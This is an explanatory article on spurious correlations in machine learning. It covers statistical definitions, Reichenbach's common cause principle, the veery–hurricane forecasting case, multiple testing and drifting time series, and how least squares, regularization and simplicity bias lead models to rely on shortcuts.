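# Spurious correlations in machine-learning models: how they are learned, why they are hard to audit, and how they affect decisions

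## What makes a learned correlation spurious?

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between two variables that does not reflect a causal effect of one on the other, or that fails outside the data in which it was found. The statistician Karl Pearson used the term in the title of an 1897 paper. Machine-learning researchers adopted it for a practical problem. A program that learns from examples will use any pattern that lowers its error, and some of those patterns stop holding once the program is in use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe a standard example, an image classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs show cows on pasture and camels in the desert, so the classifier can do well by checking the colour of the ground. It then mistakes a cow on yellow sand for a camel.

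### Basic terms

In a hypothetical example, engineers in a city build a rain forecast from records of air pressure, humidity and past rainfall. One of them adds the number of birds nesting that season on another continent, and the forecast gets slightly better. The city then uses the forecast to time its traffic signals, so a change in the bird count can now change how long drivers wait at a red light.

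A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, called features, into a prediction. For example, it might use figures for pressure, humidity and birds to calculate a probability of rain. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the outcomes in past records and adjusts numbers in the function to reduce the error. Nothing in this procedure refers to causes. The core features are those the designers intended the model to use, here pressure and humidity. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on for its predictions. A proxy is a feature that carries information about another variable and can stand in for it.

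Low error on the training data proves little by itself because, as Bell and Wang point out, infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. So developers hold back some of the data and measure the model's error on it. This test exposes patterns that exist only in the training portion, but not those that run through both portions. Many patterns run through both because the same people usually collected all the data in the same way before splitting it.

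Spurious correlations cause trouble under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it learned from. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a case from a NeurIPS 2025 paper, in which researchers tested models for reading chest X-rays from one hospital at a second. Some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at the second, but their high average performance across all the second hospital's patients hid this failure.

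### Four sources of non-causal correlation

On a popular view, a correlation between two variables is causal if deliberately setting one of them, which is called an intervention, changes the other. Two variables can be correlated without meeting this condition for at least four reasons.

- Coincidence. In 16 consecutive US presidential elections, from 1940 to 2000, the result of a particular Washington Redskins football game matched the fate of the incumbent president's party; the rule then failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016.
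- A common cause, also called a confounder. The mercury in a barometer drops before a storm because falling air pressure produces both.
- A shared trend over time. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries.
- Selection or collection of the data. If every photograph of a waterbird in a collection bears a photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird does, the signature predicts the bird.

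A fair coin would match 16 elections in a row about once in 65,000 attempts, but the match is not conclusive because people had many teams, games and rules to choose from. *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (Moneda, 2021) quotes the statistician Udny Yule, who in 1926 called this sort of link "simply a fluke". Yule meant that the correlation would disappear over a much longer run of observations.

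Selecting which data to keep can create a spurious correlation that is hard to notice. Suppose an archivist kept records only for seasons when the city had heavy rain or many birds nested. Any archived season without heavy rain must then have had many nesting birds. Rain and nesting therefore look negatively correlated in the archive even if they are unrelated.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

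The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for inferring causes from correlations in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. Hofer-Szabó quotes the short form in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." For example, if both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, one looks for a burned-out fuse, since two bulbs are unlikely to fail together by chance.

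The exact version starts from two events A and B that occur together more often than independent events would:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

Then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. A common cause C must make both A and B more likely. It must also "screen off" A from B, meaning that A and B are independent among the cases where C occurred and among the cases where it did not.

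The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical version of one of Reichenbach's examples. The leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre company eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is bad, and each actor then falls ill with probability 0.8; on other nights the probability is 0.1. Each actor is therefore ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17, or about 2.9 percent of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3 percent. On nights with bad food, the chance that both are ill is exactly 0.8 × 0.8, so knowing that one actor is ill does not change the probability that the other is. The food accounts for the whole correlation. When both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 0.88, not 1.

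Reichenbach's principle does not cover coincidences, because it concerns probabilities and people observe only counts in a finite sample. A sample can show a correlation where the underlying probabilities contain none. If an analyst compares a city's rainfall with 1,000 unrelated series and applies the conventional 5 percent threshold, about 50 of them will pass by chance, and searching for a common cause behind each would waste time. The short form of the principle is therefore too strong for correlations found by searching through many pairs.

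The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the Venice and London example similarly. This year's sea level closely resembles last year's, so the yearly figures are not independent draws from a stable distribution and do not show a correlation in Reichenbach's sense. The encyclopedia concedes that a strict ban on such series would exclude too much. An actor's illness also usually lasts more than a day, so the ban would rule out the theatre company example as well as the bread example. Moneda notes another gap, selection, where filtering on a common effect creates the link.

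The principle still helps the forecaster with the bird count decide where to look. If the link persists in new seasons and neither variable affects the other, a common cause is the natural explanation to consider. A good fit in the original records is much weaker evidence of a common cause.

### How machine-learning researchers use the word

In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal, and some machine-learning papers use the word the same way. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies the stored memories of AI agents, applies it to associations that reflect no causal relationship. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a similar definition, calling a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it.

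Other definitions don't refer to causation. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated with a label *y* if P(*y* given *a*) differs from P(*y*) in the training data. A real cause of the label would normally meet this condition too. The paper then uses a second, causal step to find which of these correlated attributes the trained model relies on.

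Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines the claim by Gardner and colleagues that every correlation between a label and a single input feature in language is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. Using a toy grammar, he shows that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would not change the label, and that changing a word can change the label even when the two are uncorrelated. Since almost every feature correlates with the label to some degree, he concludes that identifying the correlations that threaten a model requires domain knowledge. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features commonly listed as spurious do affect the label. For example, deleting "not" from a film review can reverse its verdict, but a model that treats every "not" as a sign of a negative review will still make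 mistakes.

Other definitions rest on stability. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the statisticians' definition but also say that features are called spurious because their links with the labels tend to change when real-world data shift. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) checks for such changes by comparing each contextual variable's relation to the target across the training, validation and test portions of a dataset. It treats large differences as a sign of a potentially spurious correlation. In one dataset, the link between velocity and the target changed sign between portions, while the link between position and the target stayed fairly stable. This stability does not establish whether position has a causal effect.

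*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it runs through a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its running example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance but uses the background instead. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, so the correlation exists in the world, and cleaning the dataset would not make it false. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. Steinmann and colleagues also object to the formal definition in the survey by Ye and colleagues, which requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. They argue that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be.

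Bell and Wang studied this variety in papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts. They reviewed a random 200 of 713 search results, kept 49, and added 16 that other papers cite often. In these 65 works they found four grounds for objecting to a correlation, which they call pragmatic frames (the title of an earlier version, *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (2024), uses "dimensions"). Relevance requires a model to use only what bears on the task. Generalizability requires it to use only what holds in unseen data, though researchers rarely specify which unseen data, and no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. Human-likeness limits a model to the cues a person would use. Harmfulness rules out correlations that do social or ethical damage, for instance by making a model work badly for a minority.

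A correlation can be spurious by one of the four criteria and not by another. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase drives both, and altering the tide would not alter the light, so a statistician calls the link spurious. But it is also a stable natural regularity, and a model that predicted tides from peak night-time brightness might do reasonably well. There is no reason to reject the correlation on grounds of generalizability or harmfulness. There might be on grounds of human-likeness, as few people would predict tides that way, and relevance depends on what the designer had in mind. In online abuse detection, the correlation between abusive posts and mentions of minority groups is stable, so it is acceptable by the generalizability criterion, but it is harmful because a filter that uses it will also flag innocent posts that mention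 those groups.

### Causal, stable, explainable

Much of this disagreement is easier to follow if one asks separately whether a link is causal, whether it is stable, and whether a person can explain it.

A correlation can support reliable predictions without showing what an intervention would do. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, observes that boxers typically do not wear glasses. Knowing that someone boxes is therefore good evidence of reasonable eyesight, as long as new people come from the same population as the old ones, but sending short-sighted people to boxing classes will not improve their eyesight. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its predictive models gave substantial weight to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the target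 and was related to it only through a shared confounder, size. The models scored well on the test set but did poorly on the what-if questions a manager would ask before making a change.

A correlation is stable if it holds in other places and periods, and a predictor can be stable without being a cause. Falling mercury has preceded storms for as long as people have kept barometers, though it doesn't cause them. Such a predictor can be useful to someone who only wants a forecast. A link that everybody understands, however, may be short-lived. Moneda collected news about Brazilian football clubs and tried to identify the club from the words in each article. A player's name is an excellent clue to the club, but only until the player transfers.

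Whether people can explain a link depends on what they know. A clinical trial can establish that a drug works before anyone knows how, so a link can be causal but unexplained. Plausible stories are also easy to invent, and people readily infer causes from correlations.

The bird count is almost certainly not a cause of the rain, since nobody expects that driving the birds off their nests would change the rain on another continent. It may or may not be a stable predictor, because the engineers have not yet checked whether the correlation holds in other seasons and conditions. They also cannot currently explain the correlation. If a climatologist later found a weather pattern that drives both the nesting and the rain, the engineers would know better when to expect the correlation to fail, but the forecasts already made would be no more accurate.

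## How can a distant ecological event predict local weather?

El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years, is the weather pattern most likely to affect both bird nesting and rainfall. Its cool counterpart is La Niña. Both change the weather thousands of kilometres from the Pacific. Climatologists call a recurring statistical link between the weather or climate of distant places a teleconnection.

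In the hypothetical rain forecast, the bird count could therefore be a rough proxy for ocean temperature. It could also have matched the rain by luck, or because both series happened to drift in the same direction for decades. Thirty pairs of yearly figures can look much the same in all three cases.

### El Niño as a common cause

In most years the trade winds push warm surface water west across the Pacific towards Indonesia, where it feeds heavy thunderstorms, while cold water rich in nutrients rises along the coast of Peru. During El Niño the trade winds weaken and the warm water spreads back east. The thunderstorms follow it, so Indonesia tends to be dry and coastal Peru wet. The storms also release heat high in the atmosphere, so when they move, they change the pattern of large waves in the upper winds. Those waves steer the jet streams and the rain that travels with them over other continents.

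The same shift affects animals in other ways. The warm layer off Peru keeps nutrients from rising, so plankton and fish become scarce, and seabirds that eat the fish often abandon their nests. Inland, an unusually wet or dry season changes the supply of fruit and insects. The same change in the ocean can therefore affect birds in one country and rain in another, even though neither affects the other.

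Some teleconnections are useful for forecasting. Klotzbach (2022) found that a statistical model using an El Niño index and Atlantic sea temperatures from July to September would have predicted the active end of the Caribbean's 2020 hurricane season.

When two things are correlated only through a common cause, their correlation is weaker than the correlation of either with that cause. Suppose the bird count correlates at 0.6 with an El Niño index and the city's rain at 0.5, both relations are linear, and nothing else connects the birds and the rain. The correlation between birds and rain is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the bird count accounts for 9 percent of the year-to-year variation in rain. If the engineers give the model the index itself, the count adds nothing, because the birds and the rain are uncorrelated once El Niño is taken into account, which Reichenbach called "screening off".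 The count would help only if it carried information that the index lacked, such as when the birds responded to a change before anyone had measured it.

### Veeries and hurricanes

The nearest real case concerns hurricanes and the veery, a small thrush that nests in the northern United States and southern Canada. In September and October, at the height of the hurricane season, it flies to South America across the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. Christopher Heckscher, an ornithologist at Delaware State University, had followed one population in a Delaware park since 1998. Females that lose their eggs usually try again, but he noticed that they gave up earlier in some years than in others. According to the bird magazine Audubon, neither temperature nor any other factor he considered explained the difference, and then he thought to look at tropical storms.

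Heckscher (2018), in *A Nearctic-Neotropical Migratory Songbird’s Nesting Phenology and Clutch Size*, compared the nests with accumulated cyclone energy, an index that combines the strength and duration of every named storm in a season. His data covered 18 seasons, from 1998 to 2016 excluding 2008. He used 131 nests to calculate the average date on which females began to lay, and 150 to calculate the average clutch size (the number of eggs in a nest). He had an average of seven or eight nests a year, but only three in some years.

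The average laying date was earlier and clutches were larger before active hurricane seasons. In linear models, clutch size alone accounted for 79 percent of the variation in cyclone energy (R² = 0.79), laying date alone for 28 percent, and the two together for 84 percent. Eight of the nine seasons with an average laying date before 23 May had at least three major hurricanes, compared with two of the nine with a later date. Heckscher also tested the number of nests in the study area, which is close to the bird count in the hypothetical example. Years with fewer nests tended to have more major hurricanes, but the link was weaker (r² = 0.25).

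Heckscher proposed La Niña as a common cause. Veeries spend the northern winter in the southern Amazon, which tends to get more rain in La Niña years. More rain could mean more food, birds in better condition and larger clutches. La Niña also favours Atlantic hurricanes, while El Niño produces winds that break them up. But he left the question open and said the birds might be responding to an undiscovered teleconnection.

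*This bird can predict the intensity of a hurricane season. Here's how* (Gibbens, 2023) reports a later version of the explanation that fits badly with the first. In this version, more rain means more fruit and fitter birds that can breed for longer, and too little fruit makes them stop early. But early stops precede bad hurricane seasons, so La Niña would then have to leave the birds short of fruit, whereas in the 2018 paper it improves their food supply.

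The statistical evidence is also weaker than the R² suggests. An R² of 0.79 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, which 18 pairs of unrelated numbers would produce about once in a million attempts. But Heckscher also calculated a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the seasons, and it was 0.45 for clutch size and cyclone energy. Unrelated series of this length reach 0.45 about once in 16 attempts, which just misses the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A few seasons may account for much of the difference, because his regression gave more weight to seasons with more precise averages and a straight-line fit is sensitive to extreme values.

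The paper mainly compared the birds with three sets of published hurricane forecasts, whose rank correlations with the outcome were at most 0.45. Laying date and clutch size had somewhat stronger correlations with the number of major hurricanes, at −0.55 and 0.52 respectively. But the forecasts were all issued before the season's August-to-October peak, and their record covered fewer years. Delaware State University's *DSU Research Discovers Veery Predicts Hurricane Severity* (2018) describes how Heckscher matched hurricane records to nest data he already had.

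Forecasts of new seasons are a better test. In July 2018 Heckscher predicted a cyclone energy between 70 and 150. According to Audubon, Colorado State University predicted 60 and the US weather agency NOAA predicted at most 103. The season ended at 129. For 2019 he predicted 80 to 140, despite a three-week gap in his data, and Colorado State University (2019) put that season slightly above average in its review. By 2023, he told Gibbens, his bird-based forecasts had matched or beaten the meteorological models in three of the last four seasons. This is encouraging, but the ranges are wide and Heckscher is judging his own forecasts. He had not yet looked for the same pattern in other migratory birds.

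Even if the link is real, it might not last. Gibbens reports that veery numbers have fallen by nearly a third since 1966 and that farmland is replacing the birds' South American habitat. If the surviving birds wintered somewhere that La Niña affects differently, their nests might stop predicting hurricanes even though La Niña still influenced the storms.

### Chance among many candidates

Heckscher arrived at hurricanes after trying a few other explanations. Suppose the engineers instead search 10,000 yearly series, such as bird counts, fish catches and bread prices, for anything that tracks their city's rainfall over 30 years. None of the series is connected with the rain. With 30 pairs of values, a correlation passes the 5 percent significance threshold if its absolute value exceeds 0.36, and about 500 of the series will pass by chance.

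The best of them will look impressive. The statistician Ronald Fisher's transformation converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For unrelated series of n independent values, z roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.192 when n is 30. Among 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, about one lies more than 3.89 standard deviations from the mean. Multiplying 3.89 by 0.192 gives a z of 0.75, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.63. The best-matching series therefore seems to explain 40 percent of the variation in the rain.

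If the engineers then test the 500 series on 30 new years of data, 5 percent, or 25, will pass again. The correlation will have changed sign in half of those, so about 12 series will have passed twice in the same direction. A third set of 30 years would probably eliminate them all, but few cities have 90 years of matching records.

These tests can easily miss a real link through El Niño. With a true correlation of 0.30, the bird count would pass the first test only about a third of the time and both tests about one time in eight. If the archive contained one such series, the engineers would probably select a dozen coincidences and miss the real link.

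The strength of a surviving correlation is hard to judge without a record of the search, because the candidates include every series that somebody looked at and dropped. Setter (2015), in *Spurious Correlations*, generated random tables with between 100 and 10,000 variables and ten observations of each, and found that the proportion of spurious correlations stayed constant. The number of spurious correlations therefore grew with the number of pairs, which rises from 4,950 for 100 variables to nearly 50 million for 10,000.

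### Must large databases contain spurious correlations?

Calude and Longo (2016) argue in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations simply because of their size, and that most correlations are therefore spurious. They are arguing against the idea that, with enough data, researchers can rely on regularities and stop looking for causes.

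Part of their argument uses Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about the patterns that must appear in any large enough arrangement. For example, if each of nine consecutive seasons is labeled wet or dry, some three equally spaced seasons must have the same label, however the labels are assigned. Four such seasons must appear in any 35 consecutive seasons, and five in any 178. Finding three matching seasons among nine is therefore not evidence of a cycle. Olivier applies the argument to forensic evidence and warns that a finding from big data may have more to do with the size of the data than with the case in court.

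This is a good reason not to treat the existence of a pattern as evidence of anything, but it doesn't help much to explain a particular correlation. The guaranteed patterns grow slowly as data accumulates, and 30 years of wet and dry labels guarantee only three matching seasons. A correlation of 0.63 between rain and one named bird species is much more specific, and the search through 10,000 candidates explains it better than Ramsey theory does.

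Pawliuk (2018), in *Ramsey Theory and Big Data*, follows up the argument with Goodman's theorem, applied to a diagram in which a line joins every two variables. The line is red if the two variables move together and blue if they don't. The theorem implies that in a large collection, at least about a quarter of all groups of three variables have lines of a single colour. Colouring the lines by tossing a coin also gives about a quarter, so in this case the unavoidable amount of order is roughly what chance produces.

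Calude and Longo argue that most correlations are spurious because they turn up in randomly generated databases. But the records of rain, birds and sea temperatures come from physical processes, so most correlations in them need not be spurious. The theorems also don't imply that a pattern they guarantee will recur in data collected later, so they give no reason to doubt a link that keeps recurring.

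### Series that drift over time

The calculation with 10,000 series assumed that each year's value was independent of the others. Many real series drift slowly, as the sea level in Venice does, which makes coincidental correlations far more common. Yule's 1926 paper on what he called nonsense correlations compared the death rate in England and Wales with the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation was about 0.95.

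In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that the usual tests work badly on such data. They simulated pairs of independent random walks, 50-value series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The standard test found a significant relation in about three-quarters of the pairs. They called these results spurious regressions, and they are even more common in longer series.

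In *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, Yuan and Shou simulate populations on two islands that have no influence on each other. One popular test for correlation shuffles the values of one series and counts how often the shuffled version matches the other series as well as the original did. Shuffling destroys the resemblance between neighbouring time points, so the original is more likely than the shuffled versions to match the other series by chance. With this test, between 30 and 92 percent of the unrelated pairs came out as significant, depending on how the populations changed. An alternative test preserves the resemblance by breaking a series into waves and shifting each of them in time. Its false positive rate was 4 percent for populations in equilibrium, but still 21 percent for random walks.

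Yuan and Shou compare the difficulty to deciding whether diabetes and vision loss are linked by examining a single patient. Thirty consecutive years of slowly changing data contain less information than 30 independent years, and statisticians try to estimate how much less. If a and b are the correlations between successive years in the two series, a common approximation for the effective number of years is

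N* = N × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

With both correlations at 0.6, 30 years count as about 14, and the threshold for a significant correlation rises from 0.36 to about 0.53.

The corrections can also fail. Núñez-Riboni, Chelton and Marconi (2023), in *The spectral color of natural and anthropogenic time series*, collected 1,591 yearly series on animals, climate and human activity and measured how slowly each one varied. Natural disasters showed almost no correlation from one year to the next. Populations of land animals showed more, and some fish populations and human health statistics showed a great deal. The researchers then simulated pairs of unrelated series that covered the same range, from fast-varying to slow. For the slowest series, including some that resembled real fish stocks, a widely used correction exceeded its intended error rate by more than 30 percentage points. A less popular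 method, based on how strongly the two series correlate at long delays, did better.

Analysts can also create the problem by smoothing their data. LinkedEarth's *Spurious Correlations*, a tutorial for geoscientists, smooths monthly values of two climate indices, one for the North Atlantic and one that tracks El Niño. The smoothed indices have a correlation of −0.13, and an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.013, which would normally count as significant. A test that allows for the dependence between months gives 0.27. LinkedEarth recommends removing trends that are irrelevant to the question. Núñez-Riboni and colleagues advise against this when estimating the effective number of years, because it changes the slow variation that the estimate depends on.

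### Rain and turnout in Norway

Neighbouring places resemble each other, as neighbouring years do. Lind (2015), in *Spurious Weather Effects*, studied ten Norwegian municipal elections between 1971 and 2007. Although rain on election day might affect turnout, rain 300 days later cannot. Lind related each municipality's turnout to its rainfall on each day from 600 days before the election to 600 days after it, leaving out the days close to the vote. He controlled for fixed differences between municipalities and for national changes from one election to the next. At the 5 percent significance level, about 5 percent of these irrelevant days should have shown a significant relationship with turnout, but 70.8 percent did.

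Turnout had been falling faster than the national average in the east of Norway and more slowly in the west. Weather systems are large, so rain on a given day also tends to be heavier on one side of the country. Changes in rainfall between elections therefore tend to follow the same east-west divide as the turnout trend. Rain seems to raise turnout if it increased more in the west, and to reduce turnout if it increased more in the east.

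Lind's simplest model puts the municipalities in a row and numbers them i:

turnoutᵢ = α + β × rainᵢ + τ × i + noise

The true effect of rain, β, is zero. If an analyst omits the trend τ × i, the estimate of β includes whatever part of the trend resembles the rain. In simulations of this model, a test at the 5 percent significance level found an effect in about half the cases with 10 places and in more than 80 percent with 10,000. The false effect is easier to detect with more data because the noise averages out but the trend remains. In simulations that also followed places over time, the false-positive rate reached 99 percent.

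To correct this, Lind included a time trend that varies smoothly with longitude and latitude. The results for irrelevant days then came much closer to what chance would produce, though they were still somewhat too spread out. Election-day rain still had an effect in the corrected model. Surprisingly, each extra centimetre went with about 0.3 percentage points more turnout.

### How weather forecasters filter distant links

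Forecasters face a similar problem whenever they estimate the current state of the atmosphere from scattered observations. One common method, the ensemble Kalman filter, runs a weather model perhaps 50 to 100 times from slightly different starting states. Suppose the runs that are warmer in Paris also tend to be warmer in Brussels. A thermometer reading in Paris can then improve the estimate for Brussels. In the simplest case,

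correction in Brussels = cov(Brussels, Paris) / (var(Paris) + v) × (observed − predicted temperature in Paris)

Here cov and var are the covariance and variance across the runs, and v is the variance of the thermometer's error.

With few runs, the covariances are unreliable. Across 50 runs, two unrelated places will typically show a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, so the reading in Paris would also slightly change the estimate for Sydney. A global model contains millions of values, and many small false corrections can spoil the whole estimate. Forecasters therefore use covariance localization, which multiplies each covariance by a factor that equals one at the observation and falls smoothly to zero at a chosen distance. This removes all correlations beyond that distance, including real ones.

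In 2014 Takemasa Miyoshi, Keiichi Kondo and Toshiyuki Imamura investigated what such a rule discards. In a three-week experiment on Japan's K computer, they ran a simplified model of the global atmosphere with 10,240 ensemble members. With that many members, the typical chance correlation falls to about 0.01. Meaningful correlations remained across whole continents, and some resembled the Pacific–North American pattern, a known teleconnection. They estimated that a filter needs at least several hundred members to capture these long-range correlations.

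The experiment used a simplified model and measured correlations between forecast errors at one moment, not between yearly totals. It still shows why distance is an imperfect guide to which correlations are real. With 50 runs, discarding distant correlations makes sense because most of them are noise, but it also removes some real ones. Forecasters can reduce the noise by using more computing power to do more runs, whereas Heckscher can observe only one veery breeding season a year.

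### Do AI weather models learn real teleconnections?

Newer weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, so they could pick up false links between distant places. Researchers can check for this by changing conditions in one region of the model and seeing what happens elsewhere. In a 2024 paper, Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added a steady source of heat to the tropical atmosphere in Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. The model produced the nearby winds that theory predicts, as well as large waves that travelled out of the tropics. El Niño affects rain on other continents through such waves.

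In 2025 Senne Van Loon, Maria Rugenstein and Elizabeth Barnes tested the Ai2 Climate Emulator, a model built for longer simulations. They warmed separate patches of the sea surface and recorded the change in the radiation balance at the top of the atmosphere. The resulting map agreed with the physical understanding of which regions matter most, but the model probably underestimated the size of the response to the warming that has already occurred.

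In 2025, Chris Kent and colleagues used the same emulator to forecast 23 winters, starting each forecast from the sea temperatures around 1 November. Its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly influences European winters, had a correlation of 0.47 with the outcomes. For 23 winters, that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the oscillation is a standard target for seasonal forecasts rather than one found by searching through thousands of candidates. The emulator's results for the extreme winter of 2009–10 suggest that it may perform poorly in conditions outside its training data.

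The experiments with added heat and warmed seas work because physicists know roughly what the response should be. The engineers could double the bird count in their hypothetical model and watch the rain forecast change, but they have no physical theory to check the change against.

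## Why does training keep relationships that have no causal meaning?

Training keeps the bird count because the count lowers the forecast's error, and error is the only thing training measures. Most machine-learning models come from a procedure called empirical risk minimization. Given n past examples, each with inputs xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, the algorithm searches for the settings θ of a model f that minimize the average

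(1/n) × Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The loss is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome, such as the squared difference between them. Developers want a low average loss over future cases, but they can only calculate it for cases they have already recorded, so the average they calculate is called the "empirical" risk.

The loss formula contains only inputs, predictions and outcomes. If a column recording a cause of rain held the same numbers as a column recording something that merely correlates with rain, both would give the same loss.

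### A forecast with two inputs

A small calculation shows what this means for the hypothetical forecast. Let Y be the season's rain, measured as a departure from the average and scaled so that its variance is 1. The engineers have a local pressure reading P, flipped so that high values go with rain, and the bird count B:

P = Y + noise with variance 1

B = Y + noise with variance 0.25

The two noise terms are independent of each other and of the rain. The equations describe correlations, so they don't imply that rain causes pressure or nesting. The birds' correlation with the rain is 0.89, much higher than the 0.30 in the El Niño example, to make the effect easy to see.

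Least squares chooses weights a and b that minimize the average of (Y − aP − bB)². At the minimum, the errors are uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

2a + b = 1

a + 1.25b = 1

The solution is a = 0.167 and b = 0.667, so the forecast relies mainly on the birds. Its mean squared error is 0.167. With pressure alone, the best weight is 0.5 and the error is 0.5.

Now suppose the bird count keeps its variance but loses its link to the rain, and the engineers don't retrain the model.

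| Forecast | Error while the link holds | Error after the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pressure alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Birds alone | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Pressure and birds | 0.167 | 1.28 |

The best of the four forecasts is now worse than always predicting the average. Variation in the bird count, which no longer tracks the rain, adds about 0.56 to its error. Another 0.69 arises because the forecast hardly responds to the rain itself, since least squares had cut the weight on pressure to a third of its former value when the bird count was available.

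Relying on the link can reduce average error even if the link sometimes fails. With these weights, it would have to fail in three seasons out of ten before using pressure alone gave a lower average error.

The example fits the formal definition of a spurious feature in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). During training, such a feature carries information about the outcome that the core feature lacks, but it carries no such information once the model is in use.

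### When the core feature is sufficient

In the example, the model gives weight to the bird count because the pressure reading is imprecise. By contrast, Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse a case where the spurious feature adds no information because the outcome depends only on the core feature and unpredictable noise. They illustrate this with a photograph of a boat against a blue background, where the boat determines the label and the blue only tends to accompany boats. With many more examples than input variables, ordinary least squares learns almost no reliance on the background. So a loss function that ignores causes does not always produce a shortcut.

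This changes when developers penalize large weights, which they often do to stop a model from fitting noise. The usual penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose rain depends on pressure alone, pressure has variance 1, and the bird count equals pressure plus noise of variance 0.25. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 on pressure and 0 on birds. With λ = 0.1, they become 0.72 and 0.21, because splitting the weight between the two inputs makes the sum of squares smaller.

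Some penalty usually improves a model's predictions on new data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty strength λ that gives the best such predictions lies in a range where increasing λ also increases reliance on the spurious feature. Developers who choose λ by testing on held-out data will therefore tend to choose a model that relies partly on that feature.

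Large models can behave as if they were trained with a penalty even when λ is zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a simplified network whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network without an explicit penalty on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and it still relied on the colours and backgrounds.

### Simplicity bias

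A neural network combines many simple units into layers and can represent very complicated rules, but training tends to find simple rules first. Researchers call this simplicity bias and have often cited it to explain why networks do well on new data, since simple rules are less likely to fit noise.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strongly networks can favor simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate two classes with it. In one dataset, the first feature needed only one cut. Along each of the other features, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Any one of these features was enough to classify every example.

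The networks used only the first feature. When Shah and colleagues shuffled its values among the examples, the networks' score for telling the classes apart fell to 0.5, which is chance. When they shuffled all the other features instead, the score stayed at 1.0. They found that networks also used only the digit when classifying images with a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck.

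In another dataset, noise limited the simple feature to 95 percent accuracy, while the banded features still allowed 100 percent. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. Empirical risk minimization cannot explain this, because using the bands would have lowered the error. The cause must be how the algorithm searches for a solution.

Simplicity is harder to define outside such designed datasets. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. It offers a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Bombari and Mondelli suggest that a background is easy to learn when its pixels vary together in a few consistent patterns. When they made the backgrounds of boats and trucks less regular, their models relied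 less on the backgrounds.

The bird count is simple by most of these standards. It is one number that rises with the rain, whereas pressure, humidity and wind may predict rain only in certain combinations. A neural network could therefore rely on the count even if the other measurements alone would allow a better forecast.

### Gradient starvation

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each example contributes to the adjustment, and examples the model gets wrong contribute most. For a yes-or-no prediction such as rain or no rain, the usual loss is

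log(1 + e^(−m))

where m, the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the model is more confident. The strength of an example's contribution is 1/(1 + e^m). At a margin of 0 this equals 0.5, and at a margin of 5 it is about 0.007. If the bird count alone raises the margin to 5, the example's influence falls about 75-fold, and little remains for learning how pressure and humidity matter.

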